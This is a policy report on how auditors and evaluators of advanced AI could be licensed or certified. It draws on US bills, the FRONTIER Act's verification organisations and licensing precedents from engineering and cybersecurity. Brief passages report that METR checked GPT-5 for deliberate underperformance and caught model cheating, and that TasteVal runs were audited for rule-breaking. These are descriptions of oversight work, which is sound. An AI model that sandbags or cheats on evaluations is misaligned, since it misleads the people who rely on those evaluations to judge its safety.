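Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill concerns "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two kinds of outside checker.

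The first kind would check once a year whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. The developer would choose the auditor, who would not need a licence but would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

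The second kind, an independent verification organisation (IVO), would need a licence. Only "very large" developers would have to retain one, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The IVO would decide whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which is much harder than checking whether the developer followed its own rules. It would report at least every six months, cover models the company uses only internally, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours.

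To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the tests, measurements and methods it would use;
- how it would get deficiencies corrected;
- how its methods would keep up with the technology;
- its subcontractors;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The bill leaves the definition of an adequate qualification to rules due within 180 days of enactment, along with the details of conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and minimum requirements for assessments. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists two other sets of rules due in the same 180 days.

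The rule-writers would also have to address the skill of estimating a model's benefits, which the bill does not mention. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model speeds up drug research and slightly raises the chance that someone builds a biological weapon. An IVO's biologists and evaluators might be able to estimate the added danger, but they would probably have no training in estimating the value of faster drug research. A plan that lists only technical qualifications would leave out that skill.

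The bill is more specific about how an IVO could lose its licence. The Under Secretary's rules would have to include these grounds:

- the plan was materially misleading;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously affected its work;
- it lost its independence from the industry;
- a model it verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out;
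- its methods became obsolete;
- it failed in its other duties.

The fourth ground comes closest to a test of competence because it depends on whether the IVO was right, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. The fifth suits a field in which methods change every year, because an IVO with outdated methods could lose its licence at any time.

Losing the licence would be nearly the only penalty for poor work, though. The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would verify a model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But an IVO that followed every rule and missed an obvious danger would owe the victims nothing, which makes the quality of the 180-day rules more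 important.

The scheme would also take a while to start. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due on 28 December. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence in April 2028, the very large developers would have until April 2029 to retain an IVO.

### Government evaluators or registered ones

None of the American proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed H.R. 9925 still in committee in September. Trahan then revised the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the version she summarized in November would let states keep stronger laws, which the July version would have overridden. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027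 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the third bill, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations.

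If the government employed its own evaluators, it could judge their competence when hiring, by giving applicants work tests as METR does, and would not need to define a qualification for outsiders. But it would need to attract people whom the companies can pay far more. The example of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a government can recruit such people, at least in modest numbers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports this approach in its comments on another federal proposal. It argues that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. But it also warns that a federal check on new models is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.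 The argument works for five companies but would not work for the thousands of hospitals and banks that use AI. Most of the SAFE draft also would not take effect for 18 months.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, has the lightest requirements for people who check AI. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers could pay them directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as under the FRONTIER Act.

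Under registration, the government learns who the evaluators are, while under licensing it must also decide beforehand whether they are good enough. Registration is faster, and a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. The FRONTIER Act deals with that problem by starting developers' deadline only once a licensed IVO has room for them. Anthropic would be among the companies evaluated, so it has an interest in how demanding the system is.

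No federal statute specifies what AI safety auditors must be able to do, and companies may have to choose theirs before Congress settles the question. In September several companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

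### What checkers would have to do at each assurance level

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that proposed certifying auditors and reviewing their work, describes four AI assurance levels that could make requirements more specific. They range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks with methods that hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them.

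The levels describe audits, but they imply that auditors need different skills for each one. The table applies the levels to an invented case in which a developer claims that its model gives novices no real help with biological weapons.

| Level | What the auditors would have to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rerun some of the developer's tests, read the transcripts, and judge whether the results support the claim |
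| 2 | Also compare the claim with internal records, and check whether staff use a less restricted version of the model |
| 3 | Also design their own tests and investigate what the company may have left out |
| 4 | Also prove that the model they tested is the one in use, and that nobody has altered or withheld the logs |

An evaluator and a biologist could probably handle level 1 together. Level 2 adds information security and ordinary auditing, which few evaluators have studied. Level 3 requires people with experience of investigations. The methods for level 4 are not ready, so nobody could yet show competence in them. The paper recommends level 1 as the baseline for developers of the most advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

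The FRONTIER Act's IVO would probably work at about level 2, since it would see unredacted records and cover internal use. The yearly compliance auditor might struggle to reach level 1, because the bill would let developers stop auditors from taking notes or copying documents. The bill would give every IVO the same type of licence. The public would learn more from a licence that named a level, as they can from the EU's codes, which show which systems a notified body may assess.

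### How an inspector would decide

An inspector might visit the bank in 2028, after Article 26 has come into force, to check whether a particular loan officer meets each requirement. In this example, the bank's credit-scoring system is new enough for the rule to apply.

Article 4 is easy to check. The inspector asks for the bank's training records and looks at whether the course was about lending and suited what the loan officers already knew. A bank that gave no training has broken the rule, and one that showed every employee the same general video probably has too. If a loan officer cannot explain what the system's score means, the inspector can record that, but it is not a breach.

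Article 26 is harder to check because it doesn't put a number on "necessary". But Article 14 lists the abilities an overseer needs, so the inspector can build a test from it. The inspector might ask the officer to review 20 past applications, including five in which the system made a known mistake. The officer would have to explain the scores, identify the doubtful ones and show how to override them. The inspector would also check how often officers had overruled the system in the past year and how their managers responded. If no officer had overruled it in 10,000 decisions, the officers may lack competence, authority or both.

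An officer who finds none of the five mistakes clearly fails, and one who finds all five passes. If the officer finds three, the bank will argue that three is enough, and the inspector can't settle the question from the Act. Article 14 lists the abilities to test, but someone still has to set the pass mark. The list does help, because without it the inspector and the bank would first have to argue about whether finding mistakes was part of the job.

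A more exact rule could, for instance, require every overseer to find four of five planted mistakes once a year, and any inspector could enforce it by reading a score. But the bank would soon train its officers on the kinds of mistake in the test, and a new version of the system might make different ones. A better law would name the ability and leave the cases and the pass mark to guidance that a regulator can change every year.

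The same problem arises with "demonstrated competence" in the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a consulting firm applies to audit a developer and says it once hired a safety researcher for three months. That is literally experience of employing someone with technical expertise, and an official who only reads CVs might accept it. The official would learn much more by giving the firm a week to find a hidden fault in a model. The bill would allow the Under Secretary to require such a trial for IVOs, because the licensing rules can include anything reasonably necessary to run the scheme. For the unlicensed compliance auditors, the developer would decide whether the firm was competent.

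## What happened when software engineering and cybersecurity set competency requirements?

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials 180 days to define an adequate qualification. Earlier attempts to set such standards in computing had mixed results. American engineers created a licence for software engineers that hardly anyone wanted. Governments had more success in cybersecurity. Britain and the United States certified degrees that universities already taught, and Britain made professional titles compulsory for some government work.

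### The software engineering licence

Each American state licenses its own professional engineers. Candidates usually need an accredited engineering degree, four years of experience and references from licensed engineers. They also take an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, normally in their last year at university, and later an exam on professional practice.

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers. There was no software exam at first. Until 2006 candidates could qualify through experience alone, and after that they had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering.

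The Texas licensing board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help it write a software exam. The ACM's Council refused in May 1999. In its motion, reprinted by White and Simons (2002) in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, the Council called licensing "premature" and said it would not solve the problems of software quality. White and Simons explain that the public would take a licence as an authoritative assurance that the holder can produce reliable software, and that nobody knew enough to give that assurance. In June 2000 the ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which the Council thought had become too closely tied to licensing.

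*Not Now, Not Like This*, a column setting out the Council's view, describes the disagreement on the ACM's advisory panel. Some members thought states would license software engineers anyway, so the ACM should help the states do it well. Some hoped licensing would push the field to mature. The majority feared the ACM's help would persuade people that a licence guaranteed safety. A structural engineer can check a building's plans against a building code, but software had no equivalent.

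The Texas board said it wanted to protect the public, but its licence also left out the employees of companies that make safety-critical systems and applied to consultants instead. A later ACM task force found the same problem nationally. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002), written by the task force's chairs, reports that nearly all states exempt engineers who work for companies, and that very few people write safety-critical software alone and sell it directly to the public.

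Knight and Leveson also doubted that the exams could measure the right skills. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, so preparing for it would leave students little time for computer science. The exam body had moved to multiple-choice questions after candidates challenged subjective marking in court, and updating an exam typically took three years. Software engineers also had a financial reason to avoid the licence. Courts had rejected malpractice claims against them because theirs was not a licensed profession, and a licence would remove that protection.

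### Why only 81 people took the exam

NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE organisations nevertheless began promoting the licence in 2007, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered a software exam in 2013. By early 2018, NCEES had held it five times, with 81 candidates in total. Under NCEES rules, a committee reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The committee recommended closing the software exam, and NCEES held the last one in April 2019.

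In April 2017, 15 first-time candidates took the software exam, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. The director of exams, Tim Miller, told NSPE that few software graduates were even taking the fundamentals exam, and that it is hard to attract candidates when state boards don't regulate the work. Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensure committee, also blames the fundamentals exam, because many competent software engineers have backgrounds that don't prepare them for it.

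Employers had little reason to ask for the licence, because their engineers could legally do the same work without it. Knight and Leveson doubted that employers would learn much from a test of minimum competence, except perhaps about applicants without a degree or experience.

Other engineering fields suggest that the lack of legal demand mattered more than the flaws in the exam. In 2001, about 40% of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Both fields had well-established knowledge and used the same licensing system. But states require a licensed engineer to approve the designs for roads and many buildings, and few electrical engineers do work that needs this kind of approval.

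### Britain's certified degrees

In cybersecurity, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, certifies degrees that universities have designed themselves. A university submits details of its lecturers, subjects, exams, entry requirements and arrangements for dissertations. For full certification it must also supply sample dissertations, student numbers, grades and student feedback. Provisional certification does not require these, so a new course can apply before anyone has graduated.

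The NCSC's November 2025 list has 91 entries, counting full-time and part-time versions of a degree separately. Sixty-two are fully certified and 29 provisionally. Sixty-eight are ordinary master's degrees and 14 are ordinary bachelor's degrees. Some certificates cover just one pathway through a degree, so two graduates with the same degree title may not both have taken the certified course.

Five of the certificates on the November list were already past their expiry dates. One was for Edinburgh Napier University's degree in cybersecurity and forensics, which in 2018 became the first undergraduate degree to gain full certification. Edinburgh Napier University (2026) announced the degree's recertification in June, nine months after the listed expiry date. The university maps the degree's topics to the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a reference work that sets out what the field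 covers and gives assessors something to compare a syllabus with.

### The American centres

The National Security Agency (NSA) has run a similar programme since 1999, called the National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity. It first validates a particular course of study and then designates the university. NSA's *Designation/Re-designation Requirements and Application Process For CAE-Cyber Defense (CAE-CD)* (2025) sets these main requirements for a bachelor's degree in the most common category, cyber defence:

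| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Track record | The course has run for three years and has a year of graduates |
| Content | 22 "knowledge units", of which 3 are foundational, 5 are core and the university chooses 14 from a list |
| Coverage | Every student takes the courses that teach those units |
| Practice | At least three of those courses include hands-on labs |
| Jobs | The university names the three cybersecurity roles that best fit the course |
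| Results | The university measures what students learn, submits samples of their work and plans improvements |

The NSA defines competency as the ability to complete a task in a work role. Universities therefore have to give students tasks from the three roles they named, a method similar to the one in the CS2023 curriculum guidelines. A computing department that wanted the NSA's designation could keep most of its existing degree but could not put the security content in electives.

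The programme had 365 institutions in January 2022, and the CAE Community, the network of designated universities, later put the number at over 400. Designated universities can compete for grants and apply to a federal scholarship programme. The CAE Community now also lists a "Cyber AI" designation, which it says is open only to universities that already hold one in cyber defence or cyber operations.

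### What the evaluation found

*Building the Cybersecurity Workforce Pipeline* (Koslosky, Crawford and Abdulla, 2023) compared designated institutions with the rest. The designated ones made up 9% of institutions but awarded 50% of bachelor's degrees in cyber-related fields in 2020, up from 37% in 2010. The number of these degrees they awarded grew by 227% over the decade, compared with 95% at other institutions.

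These figures overstate the effect of the designation. The designated institutions awarded 40% of all bachelor's degrees, so they are mostly large. The number of bachelor's degrees they awarded in all subjects also grew three times as fast as at other institutions. The researchers counted every cyber-related graduate of a designated institution, including people who graduated before the designation or from a different course. Western Governors University, for example, had about 2,000 graduates from its designated degree but was counted as having 13,000.

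Koslosky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the institution or the designation produced the results. Since universities joined in different years, a researcher could compare each one's growth before and after it joined with growth at universities that joined later, but this would still measure only the number of graduates. The study doesn't cover whether those graduates are better at defending a network, and the NCSC doesn't require applicants to report what their graduates go on to do.

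The American programme has nevertheless lasted more than 25 years, although in 2023 it had no authorising law or regular funding from Congress. Universities seem to find the grants, contacts and reputation worth the paperwork. Anecdotal evidence in the study suggests that some top-ranked institutions are exceptions because they don't need the added reputation.

### The UK Cyber Security Council

Certified degrees are little help in judging someone who learned security at work. The British government set up the UK Cyber Security Council, which launched in 2021, partly because employers had no way to compare the confusing number of certificates. The Council awards titles to individuals at four levels: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered.

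The UK Cyber Security Council sets the requirements for the titles in one general document, the *Standard for Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023). The Council drew on CyBOK to divide the field into 16 specialisms, such as security testing and risk management. A separate guide for each specialism explains what evidence from someone's work would meet the general standard (e.g. UK Cyber Security Council, 2023, for security testing). This lets the Council revise one specialism's guide without rewriting the standard.

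Four outside bodies assess applicants for competence, so experienced people without certificates can still qualify. In April 2026, the Council opened the Associate title to people ready for their first job in the field. They must show competence in five areas and commit to 75 hours of further training over three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Launches Associate Cyber Security Profession*.

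The UK government considered making professional standards in cybersecurity compulsory. *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022) reports that 55% of 680 respondents opposed government intervention to support the standards. Individuals sent 86% of the responses, and 58% of them were opposed, while 56% of organisations were in favour. The government decided not to regulate, but said it might reconsider if too few people adopted the standards.

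Few cybersecurity professionals have registered with the UK Cyber Security Council so far. The Council added 386 people to its register in the year to March 2025, up from 231 the year before (*Trustee Report*, 2025). By 2026 the register had just over 1,000 people, according to teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration*. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that about 143,000 people work in the field, so roughly 0.7% of them have registered.

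The titles matter most where the government buys security testing. Under the NCSC's CHECK scheme, approved companies look for weaknesses in the systems of government bodies and critical infrastructure by trying to break in. In November 2024, NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* replaced the scheme's approved exams with Council titles. Team leaders had to hold one by 31 March 2025 and team members by 31 March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. Those deadlines may explain much of the register's growth.

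Elsewhere, some companies still sell a "penetration test" that is little more than running a scanning program, according to Walsham's *Professional standards are evolving*. Walsham is a director of a security company and may benefit from stricter rules, but buyers without security staff would struggle to tell such a scan from a real test. In January 2026 The Cyber Scheme (2026) asked Parliament to put the Council's titles into a cybersecurity bill, so that regulated organisations would have to "have regard to" them. The Cyber Scheme is one of the four bodies that assess applicants, so it would also gain from the change.

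### Competence in functional safety

Engineers who build safety-critical control systems work under a different kind of requirement. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly and on time, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. The main international standard is IEC 61508, and several industries have their own versions.

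IEC 61508 makes the organisation responsible for ensuring that everyone with safety duties has suitable training, knowledge, experience and qualifications for those duties. It doesn't require an exam or a licence, but the organisation has to document this competence and keep it up to date. The organisation must apply stricter criteria when a failure would do more harm or when the design or application is new. An engineer with ten years' experience of pressure valves would therefore not automatically qualify to write the software for a new kind of braking system.

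The standard also requires independent assessment, and the assessors must be more independent when the stakes are higher. It sorts safety functions into four "safety integrity levels". A protective system that acts only when needed must fail less than one time in ten at the lowest level, and less than one time in 10,000 at the highest. Testing alone could hardly demonstrate the highest level, because by the rule of three described earlier, it would take about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. This is one reason to regulate how people design and check the system as well as testing the result.

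This is the closest existing model for safety-critical software because it ties competence to a specific task. Its weakness is that employers judge their own staff. A careless company could write generous records, so much of its reliability depends on whether the assessor, the customer or a regulator checks them.

### Checking the government's six lessons

In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, asked experts in cybersecurity, aerospace, sustainability, nuclear safety, bioethics and medical devices what makes certification work in their fields. It published the results in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). CDEI did not include software engineering, so that field's failed licence is a useful independent test of the lessons.

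| Lesson | Software engineering licence | Cybersecurity | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context is key, and certification matures late | Fits: no agreed standards or legal demand | Fits: CyBOK came before the titles | Fits: competence is one part of a wider standard |
| Build a broad community | Fits: the ACM withdrew | Fits: academics help the NSA to review applications | Little evidence |
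| Balance robustness with flexibility | Fits: exams took about three years to update | Fits: certificates expire, and the NSA reviews its criteria yearly | Fits: employers set the detailed criteria |
| Be transparent, adaptable and interoperable | Partly: many states did not recognise each other's licences | Partly: the lists are public, but each scheme is national | Partly: the standard is international, but employers keep the records |
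| Seek a broad range of views | Mixed: consultation exposed the flaws but did not stop the exam | Mixed: consultation led to a voluntary scheme with few members | Little evidence |
| Monitor and evaluate continually | Partly: NCEES counted candidates and closed the exam | Partly: assessors review courses but not graduates' later work | Partly: employers must reassess their staff |

CDEI's lessons hold up fairly well, partly because some, such as balancing robustness with flexibility, are so general that nearly any scheme could claim to follow them. Its more specific observations are more useful. CDEI found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a field's governance to mature, and that more detailed certificates go out of date sooner, as they did in cybersecurity. The Council's combination of a general standard and separate guides for each specialism is a sensible response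 to the second problem.

A government that consults widely should weigh the views of buyers and the public separately from those of the people who would have to qualify. In the British consultation, the people who would have had to qualify outnumbered the organisations that might hire them by six to one, and the two groups disagreed. A government that counts responses will tend to get a voluntary scheme, though that may be the right result.

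CDEI also warns of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers compete by making their certificates easier to get. Britain's Council reduces that risk by setting one standard and licensing the bodies that assess people against it.

### Why some requirements lasted

Demand from a law or a large buyer made the most difference to whether people got qualified. Civil engineers get licences and most electrical engineers don't, and security testers need a Council title for CHECK work but not for most private clients. In each comparison, the qualification is much the same but the demand for it differs. These are only two comparisons, and civil engineers may differ from electrical engineers in other ways, such as how often they work as consultants.

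An agreed body of knowledge helps but isn't enough. Software engineering lacked one, which gave the ACM a strong argument that no exam could be valid. The Council had CyBOK from the start and has still registered fewer than one in a hundred people. A link to existing degrees also seems to matter, because it makes joining easier. Computing graduates had to learn thermodynamics for the American licence, while the NCSC and the NSA began with what universities were already teaching.

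AI safety is in a weaker position on all three. The law does not yet create much demand, although the EU's rules on oversight will create some from December 2027. Groves and colleagues found that AI assurance professionals expect regulation and market pressure to drive professional standards, and they recommend encouraging organisations that buy AI to rely on assurance. A government could do this through its own purchases without a new law, as Britain did with CHECK.

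AI safety also has no counterpart to CyBOK, since the Singapore Consensus mainly lists what researchers still need to find out. The ACM panel's question of whether to license early or wait is therefore still open for AI. The sceptics' argument is strongest against certifying that someone can make a model safe, and much weaker against certifying that they can design a test and report its uncertainty, because examiners can already check that.

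There are also few degrees to certify. Of the safety programmes described earlier, the London doctorate has run long enough to meet the NSA's rule on track record, but York's and Florida's have not. A scheme that copied the NSA's approach would therefore have to start with computer science and cybersecurity degrees that include some AI safety.

Functional safety applies only partly to AI, because a general chatbot's job is too open-ended for engineers to specify it and set a maximum failure rate. But the rule that newer technology calls for stricter checks on people's competence still applies. Under that rule, a hospital that installs a language model to advise on medicines would examine the people responsible for the model more closely than those who maintain the hospital's alarm systems.

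## How could a competency requirement for AI safety work be set?

A hospital that wants to examine the people responsible for its language model has to decide what to ask them and what score is good enough. Certifiers in other professions have a fairly standard way to do this. They choose a job, find out what people in it do, list the abilities those tasks need, and decide what would count as evidence of those abilities. They then set a pass mark, try out the test, and decide how long a pass should stay valid.

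ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people, and ISO (2026) published its third edition in March. It covers only how a certifier should work and lists no skills for any profession, so an accreditation body can hold a certifier of welders and a certifier of AI evaluators to the same rules. The new edition adds requirements on the use of AI in certification, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026).

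### Choosing a job and listing its tasks

"AI safety professional" is too broad a job to certify, since the work ranges from training models to approving loans. This section uses the example of an entry-level evaluator of advanced AI models, who builds and runs tests under a senior colleague and has no say over whether a company releases a model.

The certifier then does a job analysis. According to INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a guide from Ireland's accreditation board, the certifier identifies the tasks, the competence each one needs and any prerequisites, confirms how to assess people, and sets the rules for recertification. INAB defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and says it can be independent of qualifications. Prerequisites have to match the competence requirements, so a certifier that required a computer science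 degree would have to show that the tasks need one.

Most of the information would come from watching and interviewing working evaluators, but published evaluations are a good start. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten working days of access and used five tasks to assess two claims about whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said it had not assessed the model's alignment or checked whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies. It also said that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. When it evaluated GPT-5 a year earlier, METR looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, used AI to catch many cases of cheating, and asked OpenAI a checklist of questions, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

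Experienced evaluators would then rate each task by how often a newcomer does it and how much damage a mistake would do. A newcomer draws graphs constantly, but a colleague will usually notice a bad one. Failing to notice a broken test environment is rarer and much worse, because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

### Six things a new evaluator should be able to do

A competency has to describe something an examiner can watch, such as "finds the test questions that were in a model's training data" rather than "understands data contamination". The table applies six competencies to an invented case in which a company wants to know whether its new model could break into a small firm's computer network without human help.

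| Competency | Practical test | Where a degree could teach it |
|---|---|---|
| State a risk hypothesis | Turn "we're worried about hacking" into a claim that a test could show to be false | Software engineering, when students write requirements |
| Design a test that could disprove it | Write a one-page plan with the number of runs, a control, and the result that would count against the claim | Statistics, or a science course with labs |
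| Detect contaminated data | Find the planted questions, among 100, whose answers were public before training | Machine learning |
| Tell real results from broken ones | Read 20 transcripts and find the planted faults | Software testing, or verification in an engineering degree |
| Report uncertainty | Judge whether 16 successes in 40 runs show an improvement on 12 in 40 | Probability and statistics |
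| Check an AI agent's work | Find the errors in an analysis that an agent has reported as finished | Software engineering, when students review code |

A good answer to the first test might be: "In at least 10% of eight-hour attempts, the model gets administrator access to a copy of a 20-computer office network." Thirty attempts without a success would put the rate below 10% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The plan also needs a control, such as a professional hacker who does get in, because 30 failures are no evidence about the model if nobody can break into the network.

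To check for contaminated data, a candidate could reword the questions and see whether the model's score falls. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided contamination in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models choose and interpret experiments, by writing eight new tasks, making sure no solutions existed online, and keeping the tasks secret. A certifier would have to do the same to keep candidates from learning the answers in advance.

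TasteVal also shows why evaluators need to read transcripts. An AI auditor checked every run for cheating, and people then confirmed each case it flagged. The most common violation, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions, was training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress. A newcomer could reasonably leave the first search to an AI system, but must be able to confirm the cases it flags.

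In the uncertainty test, the new model's success rate is 10 points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 21 points, so the new model may be no better. Real evaluations can be just as imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks about 12 hours long. The interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a report that gave only the 12-hour figure would mislead its readers.

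### Levels

SFIA describes the same work at several levels, and this approach would also suit evaluators. For example, a new evaluator should be able to report uncertainty by calculating a margin of error and listing what the test did not cover.

An experienced evaluator should also show how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions. METR (2026) found a modelling mistake in its estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and fixing it cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the same kind of data and found that counting people's failed attempts raised the estimates by 28% to 47% but changed the speed of the trend by less than 10%. A team leader would have to decide which of these numbers a regulator can rely on.

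An entry-level certificate should not suggest that the holder could do the reanalysis.

### Choosing the evidence

A multiple-choice exam is cheap and can cover a lot of ground, but like the AIGP, it tests knowledge better than ability. A portfolio shows real work, though it is increasingly hard to tell how much of it an AI system did. Supervised practice reveals the most about a candidate's ability, but it takes time from senior people, who are already scarce in the field, and a supervisor may be reluctant to fail a colleague.

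A practical test fits the six competencies best, but it doesn't always predict job performance better than a knowledge test. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pooled decades of hiring studies and estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples. Work samples therefore account for about 11% of the variation in performance. A sensible certifier would use both, with an hour's exam on statistics and machine learning and a day of practical tasks.

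### Setting the pass mark

Certifiers often set pass marks with the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. It works like this:

1. A panel of experts agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like. For a new evaluator, this might be someone a team would just about trust to run tests with weekly supervision.
2. Each expert estimates the chance that this person would get each item right.
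3. The certifier averages the estimates for each item and adds up the averages. The sum is the score a barely competent candidate should get on average, and it becomes the pass mark.

The numbers in this example are invented, with three experts and one item for each competency.

| Item | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Test design | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
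| Contaminated data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Broken results | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Uncertainty | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Agent's work | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The pass mark is 3.6 out of 6, or 60%. A 60-item test with ten items like each of these would have a pass mark of 36. But expert A alone would have set it at 30 and expert C at 42, so a candidate who scored 35 would pass or fail depending on who was on the panel. Certifiers reduce this problem by using more experts, letting them discuss their estimates, showing them how real candidates did, and asking them to estimate again.

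In 1993 a panel of the US National Academy of Education reviewed the method's use in national school tests and judged it fundamentally flawed, because it required experts to make estimates that people are bad at making. A certifier should at least compare the resulting pass mark with the scores of working evaluators, and reconsider the mark if many of them fail.

Discussion doesn't remove all disagreement either. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their differences and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the pairs on which they felt strongly confident. Even then, their estimated agreement was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. An entry-level test should leave out questions like this, because examiners would too often disagree about the right answer.

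### What a pass is worth

Every test wrongly passes some people and wrongly fails others. Suppose 1,000 people take the evaluator test and 400 of them are competent. If the test passes 85% of competent people and 20% of the others, 340 competent people and 120 others pass. About 74% of those who pass (340 of 460) are competent, so an employer who relied on the certificate alone would hire someone who is not competent about one time in four.

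The figure depends heavily on who takes the test.

| Share of applicants who are competent | Competent people who pass, per 1,000 applicants | Others who pass | Share of passes that are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | 180 | 32% |
| 40% | 340 | 120 | 74% |
| 70% | 595 | 60 | 91% |

If a government makes a certificate compulsory, many poorly prepared people will apply, and the certificate will become less reliable even if the test stays the same. Certifiers tend to forget this when a certificate becomes popular.

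Retakes have a similar effect. If everyone who failed could try once more, and the second attempt were independent of the first, 98% of competent people would pass, but so would 36% of the others. The competent share of those who pass would fall from 74% to about 64%. Raising the pass mark has the opposite effect. A stricter test that passed 70% of competent people and 8% of the others would raise the share to 85%, but it would also turn away 120 competent people instead of 60.

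The certifier can estimate these rates with a pilot. It could give the test to 20 working evaluators and 20 computing students who have never evaluated a model. If 17 evaluators and 4 students passed, the estimated rates would be 85% and 20%. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97% for evaluators and from 6% to 44% for students. The share of passers who are competent could then be anywhere from about half to about nine-tenths. Some working evaluators may also be bad at their jobs, so the certifier should pool results over several years before quoting a figure.

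### Cost and renewal

TasteVal gives a rough idea of the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took 30 hours to design and build, and they value their experts' time at $119 an hour. A version with six new tasks would cost about $21,000 to build, plus about $19,000 to pay 20 evaluators to try the tasks for a day. Two versions a year would cost about $81,000. With 300 candidates a year and two markers each spending an hour on every script, the total would be about $510 per candidate, before computing, administration and payments to the students in the pilot. This is less than the $799 that non-members pay for the AIGP exam.

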